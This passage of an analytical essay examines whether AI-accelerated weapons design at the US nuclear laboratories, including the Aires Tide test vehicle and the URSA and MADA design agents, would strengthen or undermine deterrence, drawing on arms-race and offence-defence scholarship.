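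But political scientists have long counted competition over quality as an arms race. Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the same weapons, from qualitative races, in which they replace old kinds of weapons with new ones. Huntington thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war, partly because each major innovation reduces the value of the weapons that gave one side its lead, which moves the rivals back towards equality. Williams could accept Huntington's terms and still argue that the race is relatively safe.

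Huntington's reassurance may not apply to a race in design speed. A state can lose its lead in one class of weapon when a new class makes the old one obsolete, but a state that designs weapons faster will also design the new class faster. If AI gives one side a lasting advantage in design speed, innovation might no longer equalise the two sides.

Williams's argument also goes further than the ability to design weapons. If the United States built weapons beyond the current programme, they would be additional arms. The Department of Energy justifies Genesis by arguing that rivals are speeding up and the United States must not fall behind. Chinese or Russian officials could make the same argument, citing Genesis as evidence. "Capabilities race" fairly describes the competition the United States is in, but calling it that gives rivals no reason to react more calmly.

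### What military strategies want to speed up

Many governments want their armed forces to use more AI. The Pentagon also wants weapons sooner. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January sets up seven "pace-setting projects", most of which are about using AI. These include AI agents for planning and managing battles, agents for office work, and a service that gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The department's announcement names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. The strategy also requires the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release.

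One project, Open Arsenal, aims to speed up development by turning technical intelligence, meaning what analysts learn about an enemy's equipment, into weapons "in hours not years". This is conceivable for software, such as an update that lets a jammer block a newly discovered radar signal, but not for a missile. Another project, Ender's Foundry, would speed up simulation and feed the results back into development.

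The strategy's general instructions go further. Under the heading "Speed Wins", they describe military AI as a race and call for managers to measure cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". They also state that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". A new board can waive requirements that are not set by law, and the department wants to remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification. These changes could save a lot of time, but they could also weaken deterrence if rivals concluded that the United States was fielding weapons that might not work.

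The strategy also uses the term that Williams rejects, in a passage about keeping ahead in "the AI arms race". The passage is about building computer systems from replaceable parts, so it does not show that the administration privately sees a nuclear arms race. It does show that the government does not consistently use Williams's distinction.

These projects appear to be continuing under a renamed office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office in charge became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new name does not mean that the Pentagon has superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. The head of the office promised that existing programmes would continue uninterrupted.

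Other Pentagon plans use the word "accelerate" in different senses. In a memorandum of 13 November 2025, described by the University of Arizona, the Pentagon chose six technology areas, including hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, to push from prototype to production in rapid "sprints". Here acceleration means faster development, with or without AI. In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, AI accelerates "force modernization" through better maintenance schedules and predictive analytics. The strategy links AI to credible deterrence, but mainly through wider use of AI.

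China's public plans also call for faster development. The five-year plan that China adopted in 2021 called for faster work on disruptive technologies, quicker replacement of old weapons with new ones, and faster development of "intelligent" weapons, which contain AI. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan called for stronger strategic deterrent forces to maintain global balance and stability, and for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent forces. So the Department of Energy is right that at least one rival openly intends to speed up. However, these plans mostly treat AI as something to put into weapons, and they set no goal like the American one of using AI to cut design time from years to months. They are also much less detailed, and contain little about what Chinese weapons laboratories do.

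In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government warned that its armed forces faced risks from technological surprise and a growing technological gap. American officials now describe their own situation in much the same way. Each government says it is speeding up weapons development to avoid being surprised, and each wants the other to find this reassuring.

The United Kingdom mainly wants to buy weapons faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended awarding contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for rapid use of commercial technology. It also called for a shift towards more autonomy and AI in conventional forces. Shorter contracting would bring weapons into service sooner but would not speed up their design. Of these three states, only the United States has publicly made AI-accelerated design of nuclear weapons a national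 goal.

### Whether a secret capability can deter

A capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it, and governments keep most advanced weapons work secret. Revealing a capability might deter the rival, but might also help the rival defeat it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the choice depends largely on whether a state has other ways to do the same job, and on how well the rival could respond once it knew. Their evidence includes Canopy Wing, a secret US Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet nuclear command and control. Such a method is useful in a war only if the enemy has not already fixed the weakness it exploits.

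Supporters of this view might reply that a country can reveal how fast it designs weapons without revealing the weapons themselves. If the United States announces that it can design a warhead in a year, a rival that believes the announcement will not know which weakness to fix, and can only try to become faster itself or protect its forces in general. The United States has also demonstrated its speed on something harmless. NNSA publicised two flight tests of Aires Tide, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* announced that the vehicle, made in five months, would go on display on the National Mall in Washington.

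This answers only part of the objection, because a test vehicle is much simpler than a nuclear warhead and the United States has an incentive to exaggerate how fast it can develop weapons. Williams says that the AI's outputs on the laboratories' classified computers are available only to the US government, so foreign officials cannot check how the harder work is going. The Pentagon's strategy also has a classified annex. Sceptical rivals might dismiss "years to months" as publicity and not be deterred, while rivals who assume the worst might believe it and start arming.

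The problem is worst for the quick software-based weapons that could most plausibly threaten a nuclear deterrent. If AI found a way to track submarines in data from existing sensors, announcing it would warn the rival to change how its submarines operate. The United States would do better to keep the method secret and save it for a war. Faster design would then provide a military advantage but no deterrence, and the rival would have to guess how many such advantages existed. Williams's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that still work after the enemy learns of them, as nuclear warheads generally do.

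### Whether rivals can tell response from breakout

A breakout is a rapid expansion or improvement of a state's forces that leaves rivals too little time to respond. The laboratories, computers and factories that would let the United States respond to a new Russian weapon would also let it attempt a breakout by producing a new weapon first. Jervis asked whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. That question is hard to answer here because there is almost nothing to observe before the weapon exists.

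A rival may have to react even if the United States builds nothing. Suppose the United States could field a new weapon one year after deciding to, while China needed four years to field a counter. To avoid being exposed for three years, China would have to begin three years before the American decision, on suspicion alone. It would have to start even earlier if the United States became faster. The capacity to field weapons quickly could therefore push a slower rival to arm early, whereas Williams sees it as a reason for rivals to hold back.

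Supporters can reply that weapons laboratories have long used computers. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers". Rivals have lived with American supercomputers for decades without treating each new one as a sign of war. This precedent is reassuring if AI only continues the trend in computing, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will cut design time from years to months.

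A better reply is that production gives rivals warning of a buildup. A new warhead generally needs a newly made plutonium pit, the core that starts the nuclear explosion, unless engineers reuse an old one. Pits come from a few large facilities, which foreign intelligence services can watch. If the capacity of those facilities stays small, a rival has less reason to fear that faster design will suddenly lead to a large arsenal.

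The United States is also trying to ease the bottleneck in pit production. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) dispute that the country needs new pits at all. They also criticise the NNSA's push to produce them much faster, which they say cuts corners on safety and risks nuclear instability. The NNSA sees faster production as part of being ready to respond. But faster production also gives rivals less warning time, which makes a fast design capacity harder for them to accept.

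Such a capacity would alarm rivals less if it replaced some existing weapons. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration argued that better laboratories and plants would let it keep fewer of the spare warheads it stored as insurance against surprises. Rivals would have needed some way to verify the cuts, since New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. A faster design capacity could allow similar cuts today, but Williams wants it in order to add weapons beyond the current programme.

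## The view that existing balances will absorb the change

Many scholars of war and deterrence doubt that faster weapons design would change much between nuclear-armed states. Most of them write about AI in general or its use in battle, and few discuss weapons laboratories directly, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to the speed of design.

### What the cleverer side can win

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon starts with the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion,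 and the American lead in warheads, tanks and money has not forced it to stop developing nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares a serious conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Better conventional weapons therefore help a state much less against a nuclear power, unless they can remove that opponent's ability to raise the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence protects only a state's vital interests, and Fearon accepts that the first army to exploit AI well might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

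Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, questions how much intelligence and speed help against a competent opponent, since armies learn to be unpredictable. If a general chooses between two roads by tossing a coin, even a perfect strategist will guess wrong half the time. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have found Germany the best available gamble, but the attack could still have failed.

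This is a good reason not to expect too much from clever planning. It is weaker when applied to new equipment, because choosing a road by coin toss protects the general only until the enemy has a sensor that shows which road the army took.

On speed, Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Equipment there gets destroyed so quickly that an army using AI would be limited by how well its factories could resupply it. Weisiger concludes that being first brings fairly small advantages, and that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders overestimate its immediate effect.

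But soldiers in Ukraine see a new weapon soon after it arrives and can start on a counter at once. A laboratory in peacetime can hide a weapon for years, so a rival may not start on a counter until the weapon is nearly ready. Some governments also already talk in the way Weisiger worries about. The US Department of Energy, for example, has promised to cut weapons development "from years to months".

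### Threats and reassurances

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) objects to treating either "military AI" or "deterrence" as a single thing. AI is more like electricity than a nuclear weapon because it improves many other tools, and the same improvement can help deterrence in one way and harm it in another. To deter a rival, a state has to convince the rival that it will be punished if it acts and left alone if it doesn't. Fast, automated retaliation makes the threat more believable because it is hard to stop, but it makes the reassurance less believable because the punishment might arrive before anyone could call it off.

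Faster design has a similar double effect. It makes Williams's threat of a quick response to new weapons more credible, but also makes it harder to persuade a rival that restraint is in its interest.

Lonergan also cites Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help deception more than detection. Hendrycks and colleagues listed a "fog of war machine" among the weapons that could end a rival's nuclear deterrent. Geist uses the same phrase, but sees such a machine as a reason to expect deterrence to last, because a state can also use it to hide its missiles.

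Lonergan's analysis is less comforting about developing a capability, which is probably harder to deter than using it. The state making the threat would have to describe a technology that does not exist yet and recognise when a rival was close to having it. If everyone thought the prize was enormous, perhaps no threat would be large enough, although threats against data centres, power supplies and access to chips could have some effect. This is a problem for MAIM, but it also means that deterrence may do little to slow a race in weapons design. Lonergan mainly analyses existing technology and does not predict that deterrence will hold.

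### Uncertainty can make governments cautious

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that most warnings about AI and nuclear war assume governments will handle uncertainty badly. If commanders instead keep an algorithm away from anything important when they don't know whether it works, uncertainty makes war less likely.

Horowitz thinks both assumptions can be right at different times. When a technology is new, people often trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, as when Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With experience, their trust comes to match how well the technology works. The first period is the most dangerous, because an overconfident government might rely on a faulty warning system or take risks in a crisis.

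How much risk a government will accept depends largely on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it could retaliate has little reason to depend on unproven technology, while one that feels vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. If the same is true of weapons design, a vulnerable government will rush a new weapon that a confident one would have time to test properly. A rival's weapon that threatened a state's deterrent would then both expose the deterrent and push the state to take risks in replacing it.

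Horowitz leaves AGI aside but concedes that the argument that AI will not expose hidden missiles depends on how fast algorithms, batteries, communications and strike weapons improve. If they improve faster than most experts assume, the danger grows.

Algorithms have already advanced faster than many researchers expected. To show how much experts disagree, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research by itself, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. Nine years later, as Newsroom America noted, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. That may not count as AI working by itself, but it came far sooner than most of those researchers expected. Horowitz expects hunting submarines to stay difficult, however, partly because, unlike a proof, it would take a huge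 number of small, quiet sensors with long-lasting batteries.

### Does technology decide whether states fight?

Offence-defence theory holds that war and arms races become more likely when attacking is easy. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) defend the theory and argue that critics exaggerate how hard it is to measure the offence-defence balance.

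Keir Lieber, one of those critics, tested the common rule that technologies which increase mobility help attackers and technologies which increase firepower help defenders. *War and the Engineers* (2005) applies the rule to railways, the new artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Lieber found that it poorly explained both who won and what leaders decided. Railways should have favoured attackers, for example, but an invading army soon marched beyond its own railway lines while the defender could still bring up reserves by train. Nuclear weapons should have calmed the superpowers once each could retaliate, yet both kept building weapons to destroy the other's forces. Lieber concluded that political ambition explains more about war than technology does.

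Four cases are a small sample, and Lieber thinks technology can affect nuclear deterrence. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), he and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and sensors are making retaliatory forces easier to destroy. Blagden's *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021) argues against the sceptics that technology does affect deterrence once geography is taken into account.

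Caitlin Talmadge takes a position between these in a 2019 article on emerging technology and escalation. She argues from Cold War evidence that technology rarely causes escalation by itself. More often, a government adopts a political aim and a strategy, then looks for technology to carry them out. A government that wants to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war will look for ways to find enemy submarines whether or not it has AI.

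Faster design would therefore matter most where a government already wants a capability it lacks. This is reassuring about states with modest aims, but less so about the United States and the Soviet Union, which Lieber describes as spending decades trying to gain an advantage over each other's nuclear forces. If a government was held back from disarming its rival only by a lack of means, gaining the means could change a great deal, even though technology did not create the aim.

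### When both sides do more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that even if AI speeds up both rivals equally, the gains need not cancel out.

One of their models describes an invasion across a border with ten places to attack. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at any one place. To break through, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at that place. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

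If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 of a unit at each place. The attacker sends a full unit to two of them, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units across the border. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each place. The attacker can fit only one unit at any place and would lose all of it, so nothing gets through. Enlarging both armies equally therefore helps the defender in this case.

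Their second model concerns software flaws. A flaw is useful to an attacker only if the defender has not found it. If a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* usable ones. With ten flaws and equal effort, the numbers are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
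| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, attackers at first mostly find ones the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds them all, and further searching no longer helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and expect it wherever an attacker has a limited number of openings and the defender can eventually close them all.

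Missile defence probably does not work this way, because interceptors would interfere with each other if a defender filled the sky with them. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of success and both sides fire 100 missiles, about 20 attacking missiles get past. If both fire 200, about 40 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe were considering a warship under attack, but between nuclear powers the same effect helps stability, since the missiles that get past may be retaliatory. The danger is a change in the ratio of interceptors to attacking missiles. With three interceptors for each of 100 missiles, and independent chances of success, fewer than one missile would get past on average. Aschenbrenner predicts thousands of interceptors per missile, so the calculation for equal numbers does not refute his prediction.

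### Two states that both design faster

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as equivalent to more effort, so their second model can be applied directly to AI. Suppose AI lets both sides find *k* times as many flaws as before. In the model, this helps the attacker only if each side had been finding less than 1/(*k* + 1) of the flaws. That threshold is a third for a doubling and one in eleven for a tenfold increase.

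So in this model a big speed-up is more likely than a small one to favour the defender, the opposite of what most people worried about AI would expect. But this holds only if both sides speed up together. If each had been finding three flaws out of ten and AI let the attacker alone find all ten, the attacker would have seven usable flaws instead of about two. The defender could bring that to zero by catching up, but might be in danger for a year before it did.

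The model is harder to extend from software to the weak points of, say, a submarine fleet, because it treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. A programmer can often fix software within days, while a noisy propeller may have to wait for the submarine's next refit. The reassuring result also depends on defenders making the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that in cybersecurity it assumes companies will invest in defence.

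The number of flaws is also not fixed, because two states that design weapons faster will probably field new ones more often, each with weaknesses nobody has looked for yet. The defender could search ten times as fast and still never find them all. However, if both states use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which leaves the attacker fewer to exploit.

The model's main limitation is that it describes having more of the same weapons, while faster design mainly produces different ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) says that the effects of new kinds of weapon are much harder to predict, partly because armies work out the tactics by trial and error. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage to the defence.

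Even if the advantage ends up with the defence, states could fare badly during the transition. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily to deter each other and any wars they fight are large. A strong offensive advantage makes war likely but also shorter and less destructive, although even a short nuclear war could be catastrophic.

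### Misleading analogies

Discussions of a decisive weapon often draw on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a US congressional commission proposed a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and the following year Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, considers such comparisons a poor guide to policy, but finds some use in comparing the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company who decides to release a model. Both decisions give one person great responsibility, but a launch kills directly, while a model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have time to deal with AI's dangers.

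Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) adds that developing AI lacks the clear endpoint that building a nuclear weapon had. This makes it less likely that one competitor will win everything. However, the comparison with nuclear weapons fits weapons laboratories better than AI as a whole. A secret team working towards a particular weapon, which will either work or fail when tested, is quite like the Manhattan Project.

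Historical analogies can also be too comforting. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, observes that people who look to history for guidance tend to choose stories that ended well, such as governments' control of the nuclear arms race. This criticism also applies to the sceptics, because much of their confidence comes from eighty years in which rivals usually had time to adjust.

### How fast would be too fast?

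The best reply to the sceptics is that nearly all their arguments assume gradual change. In Weisiger's argument, armies need time to invent a counter, and in Horowitz's, commanders need time to learn what their systems can do. Fearon expects a state whose deterrent has weakened to restore it, but acknowledges that shorter timelines could be more destabilising because leaders might panic.

A simple example gives some idea of how much acceleration existing balances can absorb. In this example, a state can expect ten years' warning of a new weapon and needs four years to counter it, two for design and two for building. AI then makes all the work on the weapon, and the design of the counter, *k* times faster, but doesn't speed up the building. The state now gets 10/*k* years of warning and needs 2 + 2/*k* years to respond. If *k* is greater than 4, the counter arrives too late. At *k* = 10, the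 state is exposed for a little over 14 months. If secrecy cuts the original warning to six years, the counter arrives too late once *k* is greater than 2.

These numbers apply to a weapon made almost entirely of software. If the weapon also took two years to build after it was designed, the counter would arrive in time however fast the designers worked. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong for weapons that take at least as long to build as their counters, but much weaker for software that exploits a weakness in physical equipment.

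Horowitz's argument is limited in a different way, by how quickly systems are replaced. If a force needs five years to learn how far to trust a new kind of system, and a replacement arrives every three, the force may never reach the right level of trust and could go from one period of overconfidence to the next.

In another chapter of the volume that contains Fearon's, Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of speed, arguing that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that getting through it quickly could be safer. Her argument depends on rivals being able to follow each other's progress through published test results and how much computing power they use, but weapons laboratories publish far less than AI companies. And because one new weapon follows another, faster design would not end the uncertainty.

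A government's guess about how fast its rival is developing weapons may matter as much as the rival's true speed. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks its rival has become ten times faster will expect the 14 months of exposure, even if the rival's laboratories have barely sped up.

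## How far AI has shortened design work at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

Of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia engineers most of the rest. All three use AI in design work, and their publications show that it saves a lot of time on some tasks. They have not published a case in which AI shortened the development of a whole weapon. The closest published case is the Aires Tide flight test vehicle, which NNSA (2026) describes as "seven times faster than traditional manufacturing".

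### From surrogate models to OpenAI's o3

Surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow physics simulations, came first. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combined several machine-learning efforts in a project called Vidya, partly to make design more efficient.

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Livermore surrogate, which predicts how a copper target deforms when a copper plate hits it at two kilometres a second. A full simulation takes about 30 minutes and the surrogate about 10 milliseconds, making it about 180,000 times faster. Its average error was below 5 per cent on new designs within its training range. But training it took 1,024 full simulations, or 512 hours of computing if they ran one at a time, so an engineer who wants to try only 40 designs would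 do better to simulate them directly. A surrogate saves time when a team needs thousands of trials or can reuse it on later projects.

The laboratories next adopted large language models. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the three laboratories share. o3 was then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative had brought the model to Los Alamos that May in locked metal briefcases, with an armed escort. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, where the model could work with secret data on nuclear weapons.

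Officials listed uses such as analysing diagnostic data, planning experiments and studying how plutonium ages. Staff told Vox that they also hope to find safer explosives and components that are cheaper to make. Most of this would help to maintain and manufacture existing weapons. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". His remark is good evidence that scientists find the model useful, but not that they finish designs sooner, because they could still wait months for a test.

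By now o3 is well behind the best models. Most of the laboratories' published results come from o3 or models of about the same age, so they probably understate what the same tools could do with today's best models.

### URSA and fusion capsules

The most detailed published tests concern inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. Researchers hope to generate electricity this way, but the physics overlaps with that of nuclear weapons. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a community group that monitors Livermore, points out that the laboratory's fusion laser, the National Ignition Facility, mostly serves weapons research.

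Grosskopf, Somasundaram and colleagues (2025) built a set of AI agents called URSA at Los Alamos. The agents plan research, search the literature, criticise each other's ideas, and write and run code. The researchers asked URSA to choose the dimensions that would make a five-layer capsule release the most neutrons. A program called Helios simulated each design in one dimension, treating the capsule as perfectly round and tracking only what happened at each distance from the centre.

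URSA started with a published paper on similar capsules and a hint about the yield it should be able to reach. Its first design produced no yield. The researchers then told it ten times to find something better, and it reached a nearly optimal design in fewer than 10 simulations. They compared this with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. That method needed 47 simulations in the best of four attempts when it started from 10 random designs, and 65 when it started from 50.

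URSA therefore needed about a fifth as many simulations, or fewer. This reduction saves more time when each simulation is slow. Grosskopf and colleagues note that detailed fusion simulations can take hours or days on some of the largest supercomputers. If each simulation took a day and they ran one after another, running 10 instead of 47 would save more than five weeks.

The comparison favors URSA, however, because the statistical method started from random designs and used no knowledge of physics, while URSA had a relevant paper and a target yield. An experienced capsule designer would have the same advantages, but the researchers did not test URSA against one. They also ran URSA on this problem only three times.

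### MADA and the work between simulations

Livermore's counterpart is the Multi-Agent Design Assistant (MADA). One of its agents chooses which designs to try, and others set up the simulations and run them on a supercomputer. In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate model on about 3,000 capsule simulations and gave MADA images of the model's predictions to study. MADA tried 20 designs in each of nine rounds. In the last round, all 20 passed the threshold for ignition, at which the fuel heats itself enough to keep burning.

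The ignition was simulated, and Shachar and colleagues concede that a more traditional optimisation method would also have worked. They value MADA more for its flexibility, because it can explain its choices and experts can steer it in plain language.

Menon and colleagues tested a later version of MADA on three problems involving instabilities, the ripples and jets that grow where two materials meet and can ruin a capsule's compression. In the first, MADA had to limit jetting while keeping the boundary between the materials moving fast. It simulated 20 designs, narrowed the search and simulated 20 more. Its best design scored 10 per cent better than the starting one, and the study took about 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues say a comparable study typically takes an expert days, but they did not time one.

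The second problem used the copper-impact surrogate. When the goal was the smallest jet, MADA found the best design in all five attempts with fewer than 40 trials each, while many of 100 runs of a conventional optimiser got stuck. But a physicist would have guessed the best design, because jets grow from bumps in the surface and that design had none. When the goal was the largest jet, MADA missed the best design every time.

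The third result is the most impressive. MADA ran 1,800 simulations of a heavy fluid mixing with a lighter one, adjusting ten variables to minimize the mixing. The first 200 runs produced two promising designs with different patterns of initial ripples. MADA proposed refining each design and testing each with the other's ripple pattern. The refinements took 1,420 runs and lowered the best mixing score from 0.0244 to 0.0202. One of the swaps took only 60 runs and lowered it to 0.0179. A good experimenter might also have thought of the swap, but a fixed search plan would probably not have included it.

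URSA mainly reduces the number of simulations needed, while MADA mainly reduces the human work between them. The speedup from MADA depends on how long the simulations take. Suppose a person spends eight hours setting up each round and reading the results. Automating that work would make each round 25 times faster if the simulations take 20 minutes, but only about 1.2 times faster if they take two days. The simulations in Menon and colleagues' tests took between 10 and 30 minutes, which is close to the best case for MADA.

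### Aires Tide

The laboratories used AI to produce Aires Tide, an 11-foot-tall cone that carries sensors instead of a warhead to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on the way to its target. The three laboratories developed it with the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons.

Daniel Turner, who led Sandia's work on the vehicle, says in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the team connected an AI model to its simulation software. An engineer could then ask for a structure that would hold the payload in place without letting it heat up, and the AI would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the team also used AI to decide where sensors and power connections should go. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers,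 simulated heat flow and vibration.

SIGNAL Media calls the model "OpenAI Version 3", which presumably means the o3 model on Venado. Williams, the head of NNSA, describes it as a commercial frontier model with safeguards configured for national security work.

The team printed a carbon-fibre prototype in January 2026. It printed the final version in Inconel, a nickel alloy that withstands extreme heat. The printer made the seven nested pieces at the same time, in less than six days. In May, after wind-tunnel tests, a balloon carried two smaller versions to about 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah and dropped them. NNSA counts both flights as successes. The team recovered one of the vehicles.

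### Checking NNSA's figures

NNSA says Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster. The speed figure is hard to reconcile with Sandia's account. According to Sandia, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, which would normally take about two years. Taking five months instead of 24 is a speedup of 4.8 times. A sevenfold speedup would require a normal time of almost three years, or a project time of about three and a half months.

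The two agencies may be measuring different things. NNSA compares the project with "traditional manufacturing", and a Sandia deputy director, Deborah Frincke, cited the cost figure when discussing "producing these vehicles in weeks". If both figures describe production, they mostly measure the benefit of printing. NNSA's announcement does not break down either figure, and it is unclear whether the cost includes time on two of the government's best supercomputers.

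The five-month figure also excludes the balloon drops. Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, but the drops took place in May, about seven months after work began. If the usual two years includes a flight test, the speed-up was about three and a half times.

The Genesis Mission did not start the project, though NNSA also credits the project to it. President Trump ordered the programme on 24 November 2025, at least three weeks after Sandia says the work began. Genesis may have helped connect the laboratories' computers later.

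The biggest doubt is whether the AI's design would survive the heat of re-entry, which was one of the main things the team had asked AI to improve. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and that its shock and vibration sensors worked, but it fell too slowly to test this. Even without air resistance, an object that falls from 32,000 feet reaches only about 440 metres a second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres a second, with about 250 times as much energy per kilogram. Sandia also describes the vehicle it dropped on 19 May as half-scale, and the 11-foot version went on display in Washington.

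Sandia still uses rockets to test re-entry conditions. Vigil (2026) reports in *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* that a rocket flight gave its engineers real re-entry vibration data for the W93, the first new US nuclear weapon in development in nearly 30 years.

Sandia built Aires Tide to demonstrate a concept and does not plan to produce it, so none of this makes it a failure. If the laboratories can print good test vehicles cheaply, they can afford to fly more of them and find design flaws sooner, as long as they also have the rockets and test ranges. That could help a good deal in a programme like Dark Eagle, which ran short of test missiles.

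### How much of the speed came from AI

Nobody built the same vehicle without AI for comparison, so AI's share of the saving has to be inferred from what the engineers have said. Turner told SIGNAL Media that AI freed engineers from spending "99%" of their time setting up simulations. The number is probably not literal, but his claim fits the MADA results, where most of the saving also came from set-up work.

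Printing clearly mattered too. Turner said standard manufacturing would have taken "forever". The team found that outside companies could not print the fuselage at the scale and speed it needed, so it used a government printing centre that had opened only in February. A country with the same AI model but no such printer would have lost much of the benefit.

The team also worked under looser rules than a weapons programme would. Turner called the project a "crazy variation" from the laboratories' usual practice and described the attitude as "Let's just go and see". That was sensible because the demonstrator had no warhead and needed no nuclear certification. A warhead has to work after decades in storage and must never go off by accident, so its designers need much more evidence before approving a part. Williams acknowledges these "unforgiving engineering requirements" and does not expect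 any single solution to reconcile them with speed.

According to Turner, one of the main difficulties was sharing design files between laboratories in different places. Faster design does not remove that problem, and a warhead programme would involve many more people and sites.

### The bottleneck in the rest of the cycle

Slow physical steps limit how much time AI can save, even when design takes up half the cycle. Suppose a cycle takes 24 months, with 12 for design, 6 for building and 6 for testing. The table shows the effect of speeding up different parts.

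| Change | Design (months) | Building (months) | Testing (months) | Total (months) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Design takes no time | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Design and building ten times faster | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 7.8 | 3.1 |

Making design ten times faster makes the whole cycle only 1.8 times faster. After that, better AI design tools can save at most another 1.2 months, while faster building could save much more.

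The example also limits how much of the time saved in Aires Tide could be due to AI. To finish in five months, a project that started with this schedule would have to be designed and built ten times faster, and its testing cut to 3.2 months. Of the 19 months saved, 10.8 would come from design, 5.4 from building and 2.8 from testing, so AI would account for a little over half if it were responsible for all of the faster design.

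AI's share of the saving depends on how the usual two years divide between design, building and testing, which the laboratories have not published. Faster design could explain the whole saving only if building and testing normally took five months or less, leaving at least 19 of the 24 months for design. That seems unlikely for a metal vehicle that engineers would otherwise have had to machine and assemble by conventional methods.

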